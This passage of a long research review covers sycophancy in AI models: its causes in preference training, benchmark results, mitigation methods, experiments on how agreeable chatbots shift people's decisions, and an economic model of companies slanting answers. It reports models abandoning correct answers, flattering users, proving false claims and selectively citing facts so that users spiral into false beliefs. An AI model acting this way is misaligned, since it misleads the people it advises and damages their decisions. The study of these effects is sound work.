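Despite these results, preference training may still be part of the cause. In all three model families, the answers that won comparisons produced the pattern more strongly than the ones that lost, so the preference data did reward agreement. Many of the sample answers also came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the small models may have learned from an assistant that raters had taught to agree. Yang and colleagues cannot rule this out, although a collection of human preferences they scored as a first check showed less of the pattern than either kind of training data. Their largest model has 8 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have, so each training stage's contribution may differ in those systems.

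### Disagreement about what counts

Of the 106 researchers Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they agreed much less about what it is. Each rated 24 kinds of behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Differences between the behaviours explained only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between the researchers and from noise. Averaging over so many people still produced a reliable ranking of the behaviours, though few of the researchers individually shared it.

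Changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects received the highest rating. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74 on average, but conveying deference through tone or by avoiding criticism scored only 0.21. Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered models openly giving up verifiable facts or sound reasoning. Only one covered quieter deference, such as flattering the user's competence by lowering the standard of feedback.

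A model's sycophancy ranking can depend on which behaviour a test measures. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which measures whether models give in when users dispute facts, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a test of social advice that Yang and colleagues also used.

Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are building a benchmark that measures two kinds of sycophancy separately in leading models. "Numerical" sycophancy moves the answer towards the user's belief, while "verbal" sycophancy consists of flattery, reassurance and tone, and can accompany a correct answer. According to LaMontagne, the group then plans to give people AI tools with different levels of sycophancy and measure how far their opinions shift and how good their decisions are. The group does not assume that all sycophancy is harmful, since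 some people may take advice better when it is given kindly.

For questions where nobody knows the right answer, Katherine Atwell and colleagues proposed calling a model sycophantic if it moves towards the user's position by more than a rational agent would on the same evidence. The same test of excessive agreement applies to the engineer and the cost of a bridge, and in both cases the difficulty is deciding how much weight the other person's opinion deserves.

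American legislators have tried to define sycophancy by its consequences. A California bill, SB 1119, covers behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Ye and colleagues point out that anyone applying such a law would need to know which behaviours have these effects, and the bill does not list them.

### How current models measure up

Celebi and colleagues asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. After a medical question, for instance, the user claimed to be an experienced physician and confidently endorsed one of the wrong options. GPT-5 adopted the false answer 4% of the time. GPT-4, which is more than two years older, did so 80% of the time. The rate was 94% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a very small model.

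GPT-4 gave the user's wrong answer in 80% of cases, but not all of this was sycophancy. It dropped a correct answer for the user's in 54% of cases and a different wrong answer in 17%. That leaves 9% in which it had evidently made the same mistake before the user spoke.

Some deference would also be sensible if the credentials were real. GPT-4 answered 72% of the plain questions correctly. If experienced physicians were right 90% of the time, and mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong options, the physician would be right about 74% of the time when the two disagreed. With a model that was 95% accurate, the same physician would be right in only 31% of disagreements, so the model should usually keep its answer. Weaker models may therefore defer more partly because they have less reason to keep their own answers. But Celebi and colleagues tested only false claims, so their results don't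 show whether a model that resists false claims would also resist true ones.

Sycophancy varies by subject. Celebi and colleagues report that models went along with false claims 94% of the time in international law, compared with 43% in elementary mathematics. These figures presumably describe one of the weaker models, since several of the stronger ones gave in to 11% of claims or fewer overall. Ignorance cannot be the main reason for the high rate in international law, because accuracy on those questions was 85% without the false claim, though models may still comply most where they are least certain.

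The ease of checking a claim may matter more. *BrokenMath* (2025), a test that gives models false theorems to prove, found less sycophancy in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics, where claims are harder to refute by manipulating symbols. In some geometry problems, a model's first approach indicated that the user's claim was wrong. The model then wrote that a different kind of argument might still support the claim, and produced a flawed proof.

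*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) separates sycophancy from honest agreement by presenting a model with each side of a question in turn. On cats versus dogs, the model it tested agreed with 100% of users on one side and 95% on the other. On evolution, it agreed with every user on one side and none on the other. On remote work, it agreed with 100% on one side and 10% on the other, which suggests that it favoured one side regardless of the user's view. Agreeing with both cat lovers and dog lovers is probably harmless, but the model also agreed with most users on both sides of a factual question about sugar.

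*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that AI tutors' rates of sycophancy ranged from 10.4% in biology to 17.5% in chemistry. Other AI models graded the answers and disagreed on 14.1% of one tutor's answers and 9.3% of another's, mostly where an answer mixed sympathy, hedging and correction. With that much disagreement, a difference of seven points between subjects is hard to interpret.

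Sycophancy may be more common in real use than short tests suggest. Ye and colleagues cite data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Pushback may have caused the difference, or users may push back most on the kind of personal question where Claude was already more likely to agree.

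Evidence conflicts on whether newer models are improving. According to Губайловский's Russian press report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described. Three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared 102 models in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and saw no upward trend. GPT-5 clearly improved at resisting false experts, but Ye and colleagues note that it remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's questions about personal problems.

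### The analyst and the assistant

Prendergast's analyst values a company for a leader who can't verify the answer, and his pay depends on how close he comes to her own estimate. Preference training has a counterpart for most parts of that story:

| | Prendergast's firm | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A superior who cannot verify the answer | A rater who cannot check it |
| What earns the reward | A report close to her opinion | An answer that wins comparisons |
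| The hint | An impression of what she thinks | The opinion written in the prompt |
| Cost of careful work | The worker's time and trouble | None to the model |
| When the slant arises | At each report | During training, for all later users |
| If the reward disappears | The report becomes honest | The model may still agree |

Of these parallels, the one between the analyst's superior and the rater is the least exact. The superior rewards reports that match her own opinion. A rater reads an opinion that someone else may have written, and can choose an answer that agrees with it without sharing that opinion, because the answer seems to suit the user. Thumbs-up ratings are closer to the superior's case, because the user who reveals her opinion also rewards the answer. She may reward agreement even if she doesn't enjoy flattery, because, as Gentzkow and Shapiro showed for newspapers, someone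 who cannot check a report has good reason to think better of a source that confirms what she believes.

An AI system usually gets a clearer hint of the user's opinion than an analyst gets of his leader's. An analyst who knows his leader's exact figure repeats it, and she learns nothing. A user who states her opinion outright may still learn something, because raters also reward accuracy when they can recognise it, which pulls the system's answer back towards the facts. She also knows exactly what she wrote and can ask again in a new conversation without it, whereas a leader can't make an analyst forget what he heard in a meeting.

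A language model also has no wage, no career and no dislike of hard work. The firm in Prendergast's paper has to pay its analyst a bonus to make him careful, but a developer doesn't have to pay a model to try. The developer faces a different trade-off, because the comparisons that reward agreement also train the model to be clear, polite and useful. It is hard to remove the agreement without weakening those qualities too.

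Prendergast's analyst and the AI models differ most when the reward is gone. The analyst reports honestly on a flat salary because he conformed only for the money. The models that Yang and colleagues tested already agreed with users before any preference training, and a finished model keeps agreeing when nobody is scoring its answers. Its agreement looks more like habit than calculation, and changing the reward does not affect a model already in use until its developer retrains it.

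Most researchers now treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's answers and make no claim about the model's motives, which they usually can't observe. But habit may not fully explain sycophancy. Ye and colleagues describe work by Carson Denison and others in which models that had learned to seek approval in simple exchanges went on to pursue rewards more strategically. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, the company that trains the model does the calculating.

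### Reducing agreement

Developers can reward models for disagreeing when disagreement is warranted. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI introduced a training signal that targets sycophancy, according to a reference note in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). The company reported that sycophancy on its own test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5. The improvement evidently did not extend to every kind of agreement, given GPT-5's results on ELEPHANT. Other training goals can also counteract efforts to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues cite a finding that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them substantially more sycophantic.

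A more direct method is to alter the model's internal activity while it writes. Yang and colleagues did this in three models by subtracting the pattern of activity that accompanies agreement, then had another model score the answers to 20 questions containing mistaken beliefs. Sycophancy fell from 27 to 16 points out of 100 in one model, with almost no loss of coherence. It fell by 5 or 6 points in the other two, which could be chance in so small a test.

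Users can keep their opinions to themselves, as Prendergast's leader should. In the experiment by Celebi and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 72% of questions correctly when the user offered no opinion and 18% when the user confidently asserted a false one. Withholding a false opinion would help far less with GPT-5. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models in *SWAY* and found that sycophancy increased with the certainty the user expressed, so "I wonder whether" is safer than "I am sure that".

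Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to be sycophantic reduced the problem moderately and sometimes made it worse. Teaching models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked much better. It brought sycophancy close to zero in all six models, and the models still responded to genuine evidence.

When the answer is a number, a user can estimate by hand how much her opinion sways a model. Suppose she asks what a project will cost, says she expects 10 million, and gets the answer 12 million. In a new conversation she says she expects 20 million and gets 17 million. Her stated expectation rose by 10 million and the answer by 5 million, so the model gives her opinion half the weight. If it does so both times, its estimate without her opinion is 14 million, because halfway from 14 to 10 is 12 and halfway from 14 to 20 is 17. Real models won't follow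 such a neat rule, but a large gap between the two answers is still a useful warning that her opinion is swaying the model.

Rewarding models for verifiably correct answers did not make them less agreeable overall in Yang and colleagues' study, even though such training seems to remove the incentive to please users. Two of the three models went through a final stage of this kind. In one of them, OLMo 3, the rate of siding with the user's opinion rose from 82% to 94%, the largest increase at any stage after training on sample answers, and the rate of abandoning correct answers rose from 64% to 68%. The other model changed little. Perhaps the exercises never included a user with a wrong opinion, so the training never rewarded disagreeing with one.

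In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by training models on made-up examples in which users state opinions on claims that are plainly true or false, so that the right answer doesn't depend on what the user thinks. The examples need to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. A model trained only on examples with mistaken users could learn to contradict everyone, and users would then learn as little from its disagreement as from a yes-man's agreement.

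Such an overcorrection could stop models from correcting wrong answers. In SycEval, when users disputed the models' answers, the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in about 15% of cases and a wrong answer to a correct one in about 44%. SycEval counts both changes as sycophancy, but a model that never gave way would have missed almost three corrections for every error it avoided.

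## Whether agreeable AI advice distorts decisions

When an AI model drops a correct answer because the user objects, it gives worse advice, but the user may still decide well. Like a leader who knows that her advisers conform, she may expect the chatbot to agree with her, allow for it, and still learn from the rest of the reply. Or she may treat the agreement as a second opinion and become surer of a mistake. Experiments since 2025 support both possibilities. Agreeable AI made people more stubborn about their quarrels and more certain of their politics, but in a study of 30 kinds of economic and social decision, it moved them away from their first inclinations.

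### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 posts, other Reddit users had judged against the poster. One poster had left rubbish in a park that had no bins, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The general requests also had human answers, which came from professional advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper with the same title).

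The *Science* paper's best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is almost certainly a gap in percentage points, though most readers will take it for a ratio. On the general requests, humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of their answers, and the paper puts the models 48% higher. As a ratio, that would mean a rate of 58% for the models, but the chart labels each model's bar with its difference from 39%, which makes their average rate 87%. On the Reddit posts, the models' rate was 51% and the human rate was zero, so no ratio is possible. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49, which matches the quoted figure.

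That average is not very useful, because the researchers chose Reddit posts with a human rate of zero and give no human rate for the harmful acts. Comparing 87% with 39% is more informative, but it leaves out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. A typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had found them in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken their side. They read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or criticised it. In a third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that did one or the other. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.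 The table gives the average rating after endorsement minus the average after criticism:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but a point on a seven-point scale is a lot for one short chat. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its effect.

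However, no participants went without advice or got a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, participants' average rating for being in the right was about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after endorsement. If people who had consulted nobody would also have averaged 5.2, the critical chatbot caused the entire difference. Also, nobody had judged who was at fault in these real conflicts, so a participant who refused to apologise was not necessarily mistaken.

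### Surer but no wiser

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated their position on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to chatbots. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made opinions more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect.

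Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts changed people's opinions, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. People who want flattery without being misled might therefore ask for praise and facts from both sides. Participants mostly missed the slant, since they thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models did not change attitudes in these experiments. Only models that the researchers had made especially agreeable or disagreeable did, and not always.

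An ordinary model did mislead people in Batista and Griffiths (2026), *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They gave 557 people a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers are even. Most people think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence:

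| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm every guess. Nearly all its users were wrong at the end, and on average they were slightly more confident than at the start. Flattery does not seem to have been the cause. A fifth chatbot was told to praise participants but given no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

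A perfectly logical person could make the same mistake. Suppose the puzzle uses only even numbers up to 20. They form 1,000 possible sequences, and in eight of them the numbers go up by two. A user who has seen 2-4-6 thinks it equally likely that the rule is "even" or "up by two", and tells the chatbot "up by two". It replies with 8-10-12. If she believes the chatbot picked this at random from all the sequences that obey the rule, she becomes 99% sure of "up by two", because 8-10-12 had a one in eight chance of being picked under that rule and a one in 1,000 chance under "even". But the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because of what she had said, so it gives her no new reason to favour either rule.

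Among a hundred such users, about half would name each rule. Each would receive examples of the rule they named, and nearly all would become almost certain of it. The group's average belief in "up by two" would still be 50%, no closer to the truth than before. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general when a chatbot draws its examples from whichever rule the user names.

The puzzle exaggerates the danger in one respect, because participants could not test their own sequences and relied on the chatbot for all further evidence. Dropouts are a smaller concern. In the random-sequence group, 16% of participants gave no final confidence rating, but even if none of them had found the rule, about a quarter of the group would still have done so.

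### How an ideal reasoner can be misled

The user in this example goes wrong because she does not know how the chatbot picks its examples. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether knowing would protect her. They wanted to explain reports of people who came to believe outlandish things during long conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral.

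In one model, a user starts undecided about a question such as whether vaccines are safe, which we can suppose they are. In each round she voices an opinion, and the surer she is that vaccines are dangerous, the more often she says so. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of news, each with a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming, and mentions one.

If the chatbot picks at random, she hears alarming news 40% of the time and gradually learns the truth. Each item multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she would need to hear twelve more alarming items than reassuring ones to become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. That happens in fewer than one conversation in a hundred.

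Now suppose the chatbot always mentions the news that suits her, but never invents any. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can find at least one alarming item 64% of the time, because it has two to choose from:

1 − 0.6² = 0.64

When she says they are safe, she hears alarming news only if both items are alarming, which happens 16% of the time. If x is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next item is alarming is therefore

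0.64x + 0.16(1 − x)

This exceeds one half once x is above about 71%. If by bad luck she hears three more alarming items than reassuring ones early on, she goes from 50% to 77%. From there, the true news she hears tends to push her further from the truth, and she asks for it more often as she becomes surer.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot invented news in every reply to please the user, half of the simulated users who trusted it ended up 99% sure of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced this risk but did not eliminate it. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more users became convinced of something false than with an impartial chatbot.

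They then gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot might behave, but she had to work out from its replies how often it was flattering her. This helped her a great deal. When the chatbot could invent things, she was most at risk if it was moderately sycophantic, because constant agreement was easy to spot. A chatbot that stuck to the truth misled informed users more often than one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

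The danger to the informed user is real but small. Even someone who judges evidence perfectly will be wrong about once in every hundred times she is 99% sure. A standard result in probability theory implies that an undecided user who knows the chatbot's strategy will become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, however long she talks. This limit is an average over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. A user who trusts the chatbot completely has no such protection. Real users are somewhere between the two and, unlike the user in the model, can also ask someone else. Chandra and colleagues accept that some of the remaining increases are small, but quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

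### Thirty decisions with and without AI

To find out whether AI advice makes decisions worse, researchers need to compare the decisions people make with it to those they would have made without it, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, drawn at random from 30 that economists often study. Some had correct answers, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on the participant's tastes or values, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most involved real money.

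Before each decision, the participant said which way she was leaning, for example towards giving the stranger a substantial amount or towards giving little or nothing. She then made about a third of her decisions straight away. Before another third, she talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that imitated ChatGPT. Before the rest, she talked with one that had an extra instruction to help her feel confident in her leaning.

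The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning and 38% opposed it. It also tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

Yet the ordinary AI brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the two groups' choices in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers usually vary, so that they could compare dollars with hours or percentages. Without AI, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat with the ordinary AI, those leaning towards higher choices chose 0.11 lower and those leaning towards lower choices chose 0.10 higher. This shrank the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

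The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. In ten of those, the change was statistically significant by a loose standard that chance alone would meet a tenth of the time. The gap widened by that standard in only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, and with 30 tasks, one such result could easily be luck.

People's decisions can move closer together without improving, because two people who disagree about how much to give a stranger may both be right for themselves. In tasks with a correct answer, however, participants' errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after a chat with the ordinary AI. Participants also became more confident, both in these tasks and in those without a correct answer, where nobody can tell whether the extra confidence was justified.

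Most of the experts surveyed did not expect these results. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82.3% thought that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart. Only 10% predicted that it would bring them together by as much as it did. The survey drew the experts' attention to sycophancy before asking for their predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic. Their predictions are still some evidence against the complaint that Conlon and Schwardmann chose decisions in which nobody would expect sycophancy to matter.

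The chatbot with the extra instruction was much more one-sided, with 77% of its arguments supporting the participant's leaning. The gap with this chatbot was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without AI, a difference that could be chance. The extra agreement cancelled nearly all of the narrowing that the ordinary chatbot produced, but it did not leave people further apart than if they had not used AI. About a tenth of the experts had expected it to put people off so much that they changed their minds, but this did not happen.

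Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether commercial models are more sycophantic than the ones in the experiment by sending the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three quarters were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the version with the extra instruction. They tested only first replies, so they would have missed any model that becomes more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

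Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, people were 13% more willing to return to an AI that endorsed their conduct, but the alternative was an AI that criticised it. People may well like an adviser who mostly agrees with them without wanting one who agrees even more.

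### Discounting the slant that users expect

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary chatbot did so little damage because people expect AI to take their side and correct for it. In their model, two users with different opinions consult the same AI. The AI has its own evidence but slants its advice toward each user's opinion. Both users know how large the slant usually is and subtract that amount.

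Suppose one manager expects a project to cost 12 million, another expects 8 million, and the AI's evidence points to 10 million. If the slant is 1 million, the AI tells the first manager 11 million and the second 9 million. Both have learned to expect a slant of 1 million, so both work back to 10 million. If they give the AI's evidence the same weight as their own opinions, they end up at 11 million and 9 million, and the gap between them has halved. In general, if w is the weight they give to the AI's evidence,

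change in the gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

With w at one half and an original gap of 4 million, the formula gives these results:

| Actual slant (millions) | Slant the managers expect | Gap after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |

Slant that users expect has no effect on the gap, however large the slant is. Only unexpected slant pushes them apart, and in this example it has to exceed 2 million before they end up further apart than they began. The model also fits the result for the chatbot with the extra instruction, if participants discounted the agreement they were used to from ChatGPT and took the rest at face value.

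However, the experiment does not prove that people discount the AI's advice for slant. Managers who expect no slant also move closer together, from 4 million apart to 3 million, because a small slant leaves most of the AI's evidence intact. The ordinary chatbot's results could come from trusting users who learned from the 38% of arguments that opposed their views.

Conlon and Schwardmann's best evidence for discounting is that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less. The frequent users may have learned to expect agreement, or they may just be better at getting useful answers. Other findings suggest that many people do not notice the slant. Some participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues thought agreeable chatbots were unbiased, and those in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called such chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest"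 even when the chatbots only echoed the user. People might still discount the advice out of habit, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not report measuring how much slant their participants expected.

Even managers who correctly discount the AI's average slant lose some of the benefit of its advice if the slant varies unpredictably. If each manager's opinion and the AI's evidence both have an error variance of 4, combining them reduces the variance to 2 when the slant is predictable. If the slant also has a variance of 4, the AI's message has an error variance of 8 after the correction. The managers should then give it a third of the weight instead of half, and their final variance is about 2.7. They are not misled on average, but they lose a third of the benefit of the advice. The leader who discounts her analyst's valuation has the same problem.

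The AI in this model also slants its advice by the same amount however wrong the user is, like the division head who always wants a slightly bigger factory. An AI that behaves like a yes-man would be harder to correct for. If its evidence points to a cost of 10 million and it goes halfway to the user's figure, it tells a manager who expects 12 million that the cost is 11 million, but tells one who expects 30 million that it is 20 million. A user accustomed to slants of 1 million would correct the 20 million only to 19 million.

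### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results conflict less than they seem to:

| Experiments | Main comparison | Subject | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | AI that criticises | Personal conflicts | Feelings and intentions |
| Rathje and colleagues | AI that disagrees | Politics | Opinions and certainty |
| Batista and Griffiths | AI that gives random evidence | A number puzzle | Answers and confidence |
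| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | 30 economic and social tasks | Choices, mostly with money at stake |

The choice of comparison group probably matters most. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have correctly reported that the more sycophantic one left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other, which would have seemed to support the other three studies. Comparison with the group that had no AI shows that neither chatbot pushed people apart. Similarly, in the number puzzle, people learned more from random sequences than from the ordinary chatbot, but people who saw no sequence after 2-4-6 might have done no better than the chatbot's users.

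An AI can also add more to some decisions than to others. A participant who has forgotten how tax brackets work will benefit from an AI's explanation even if it comes with flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's views moved closer together when the AI stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. In a quarrel, the AI has only one side's account, and it could help most by asking about the other side. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies that endorsed the user were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

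Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between their moral tasks and the rest, so their results don't support the conclusion that agreeable AI is harmless in practical matters and harmful in moral ones. However, the moral tasks involved small sums and strangers, and nobody had to admit to having behaved badly. We still don't know whether an ordinary chatbot makes people less willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. An experiment like the live chats, but with a third group who only thought about their conflict, could help to answer this.

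People may also tell a researcher things that they would not act on. Someone can feel more in the right after a chat and still apologise the next day. The choices that Conlon and Schwardmann recorded are better evidence of behaviour, because most of them had money at stake, if only a few dollars.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the spiral that Chandra and colleagues describe, which can take dozens of exchanges. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, a conversation had about nine messages before participants moved on to a different decision. Rare delusions would also barely change the average results. If one user in a thousand became deluded, a sample of 1,510 would include only one or two such people. AI advice could therefore slightly improve most people's decisions while seriously harming a few.

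### Managers and executives

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, and they had no staff, shareholders or reputation to consider. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks resemble a manager's work, such as forecasting a company's earnings or deciding how much cola to produce before knowing the demand. But participants who choose the wrong amount of cola lose part of a small bonus, and they have not spent months defending the plan to a board.

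In an experiment reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the participants who had talked to peers.

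This study is a warning about confidence, but it is weak evidence about sycophancy. ChatGPT may have encouraged optimism because Nvidia's shares had been rising for years, whatever the executive had said. The study compared using ChatGPT with talking to colleagues rather than with deciding alone, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT was worse than no advice. Every forecast was also for Nvidia, and the more optimistic group might have been more accurate about a company whose share price was about to jump.

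There is otherwise little evidence on leaders. They may not respond to agreeable AI as the public does, because a chief executive may already hear a good deal of agreement from colleagues. In the survey by Park, Westphal and Stern, chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident. A leader used to flattery might discount an AI's praise, or might treat it as independent confirmation because an AI has no career to protect. Researchers could test this by recording executives' initial views, having some decide with an AI and others without one, and then tracking what their companies do.

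## Why an AI company might choose agreement

An executive might trust an AI's agreement because the AI has no career to protect. But the company that trains the AI wants to keep its customers. If agreement helps with that, the company may train the AI to agree, or notice that it already tends to agree and leave this uncorrected. Cheng and Reshidi show that a company could choose agreement even when its customers don't reward it.

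### Living up to the advertising

Companies advertise what their assistants do best. A user can learn little from a high score in graduate-level mathematics about how well an assistant will handle her taxes or her business, so she has to judge that from its answers. In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, she knows that the assistant may be less precise on her topic than advertised. The company wants her to believe it is as precise as advertised, because she will leave once she is sure enough that it isn't. Before she asks anything, the company fixes a rule, called a reporting policy, for turning the assistant's best estimate into the answer it gives.

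An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's belief than the assistant's best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. The best estimate already gives the user's belief the weight it deserves.

Suppose a user expects a project to cost 40 million, and her expectations typically miss by 10 million. The assistant's evidence is equally reliable and points to 50 million, so its best estimate is 45 million. If the user's belief has a precision of 1, the assistant's evidence also has a precision of 1, but the company advertises a precision of 3.

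An assistant as good as advertised would give its evidence three quarters of the weight instead of half, so its answers would be bolder. Over many such questions they would typically lie 8.7 million from the user's belief, compared with 7.1 million for the real assistant's honest answers. If users never check, the company does best by stretching every answer until the two spreads match:

stretch = √(advertised weight / actual weight) = √(0.75 / 0.5) ≈ 1.22

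The assistant's best estimate is 5 million above the user's belief. The policy stretches this to 6.1 million, and the assistant answers 46.1 million.

When the answer is a number, a good source's answers are farther from what people expect than a poor source's. Gentzkow and Shapiro found the opposite for newspapers that name one of two possibilities, where readers took agreement with their expectations as a sign of quality.

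### What a check reveals

The company's loss in this theory is the amount by which an average answer, together with any check that follows, lowers the logarithm of the user's odds that the assistant is as good as advertised. It has three parts:

loss = mismatch in spread + D × chance of a check + chance of a check × (distortion)² / 2v

D is the average damage from checking an honest answer, and v is the error variance of the advertised assistant's answers. The last part is the extra error that a check exposes when the policy has moved the answer away from the best estimate. The last two parts are averages over all answers. In the example, even honest answers from the weaker assistant typically miss by 7.1 million, compared with 5 million for the advertised assistant. The mismatch in spread hurts the company even if nobody checks, because users know the policy and therefore how often each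 answer would come from the weaker assistant.

If the user checks every answer, the loss in the example is:

| Answer to the user's question | Mismatch in spread | Honest error | Distortion | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million (honest) | 0.036 | 0.153 | 0 | 0.189 |
| 45.5 million | 0.012 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.174 |
| 46.1 million | 0 | 0.153 | 0.051 | 0.204 |

The best policy still exaggerates, but only to about 45.5 million. A small exaggeration removes most of the mismatch and adds little to the last part, which depends on the square of the distortion. If the user gives up on the assistant when her odds have fallen to a tenth of their original level, she would leave after about 12 honest answers or about 13 slightly exaggerated ones. If she never checked, she would stay for about 64 questions with honest answers, and permanently with answers exaggerated to 46.1 million.

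Cheng and Reshidi prove that a company always exaggerates when users check every answer with the same probability. More frequent checks only reduce the exaggeration. They also prove that complete honesty is never the company's best policy, whatever pattern the checks follow.

### Checking only the surprising answers

People are probably more likely to check an answer that surprises them than one they expected. This gives an AI company a reason to keep answers close to what users already believe.

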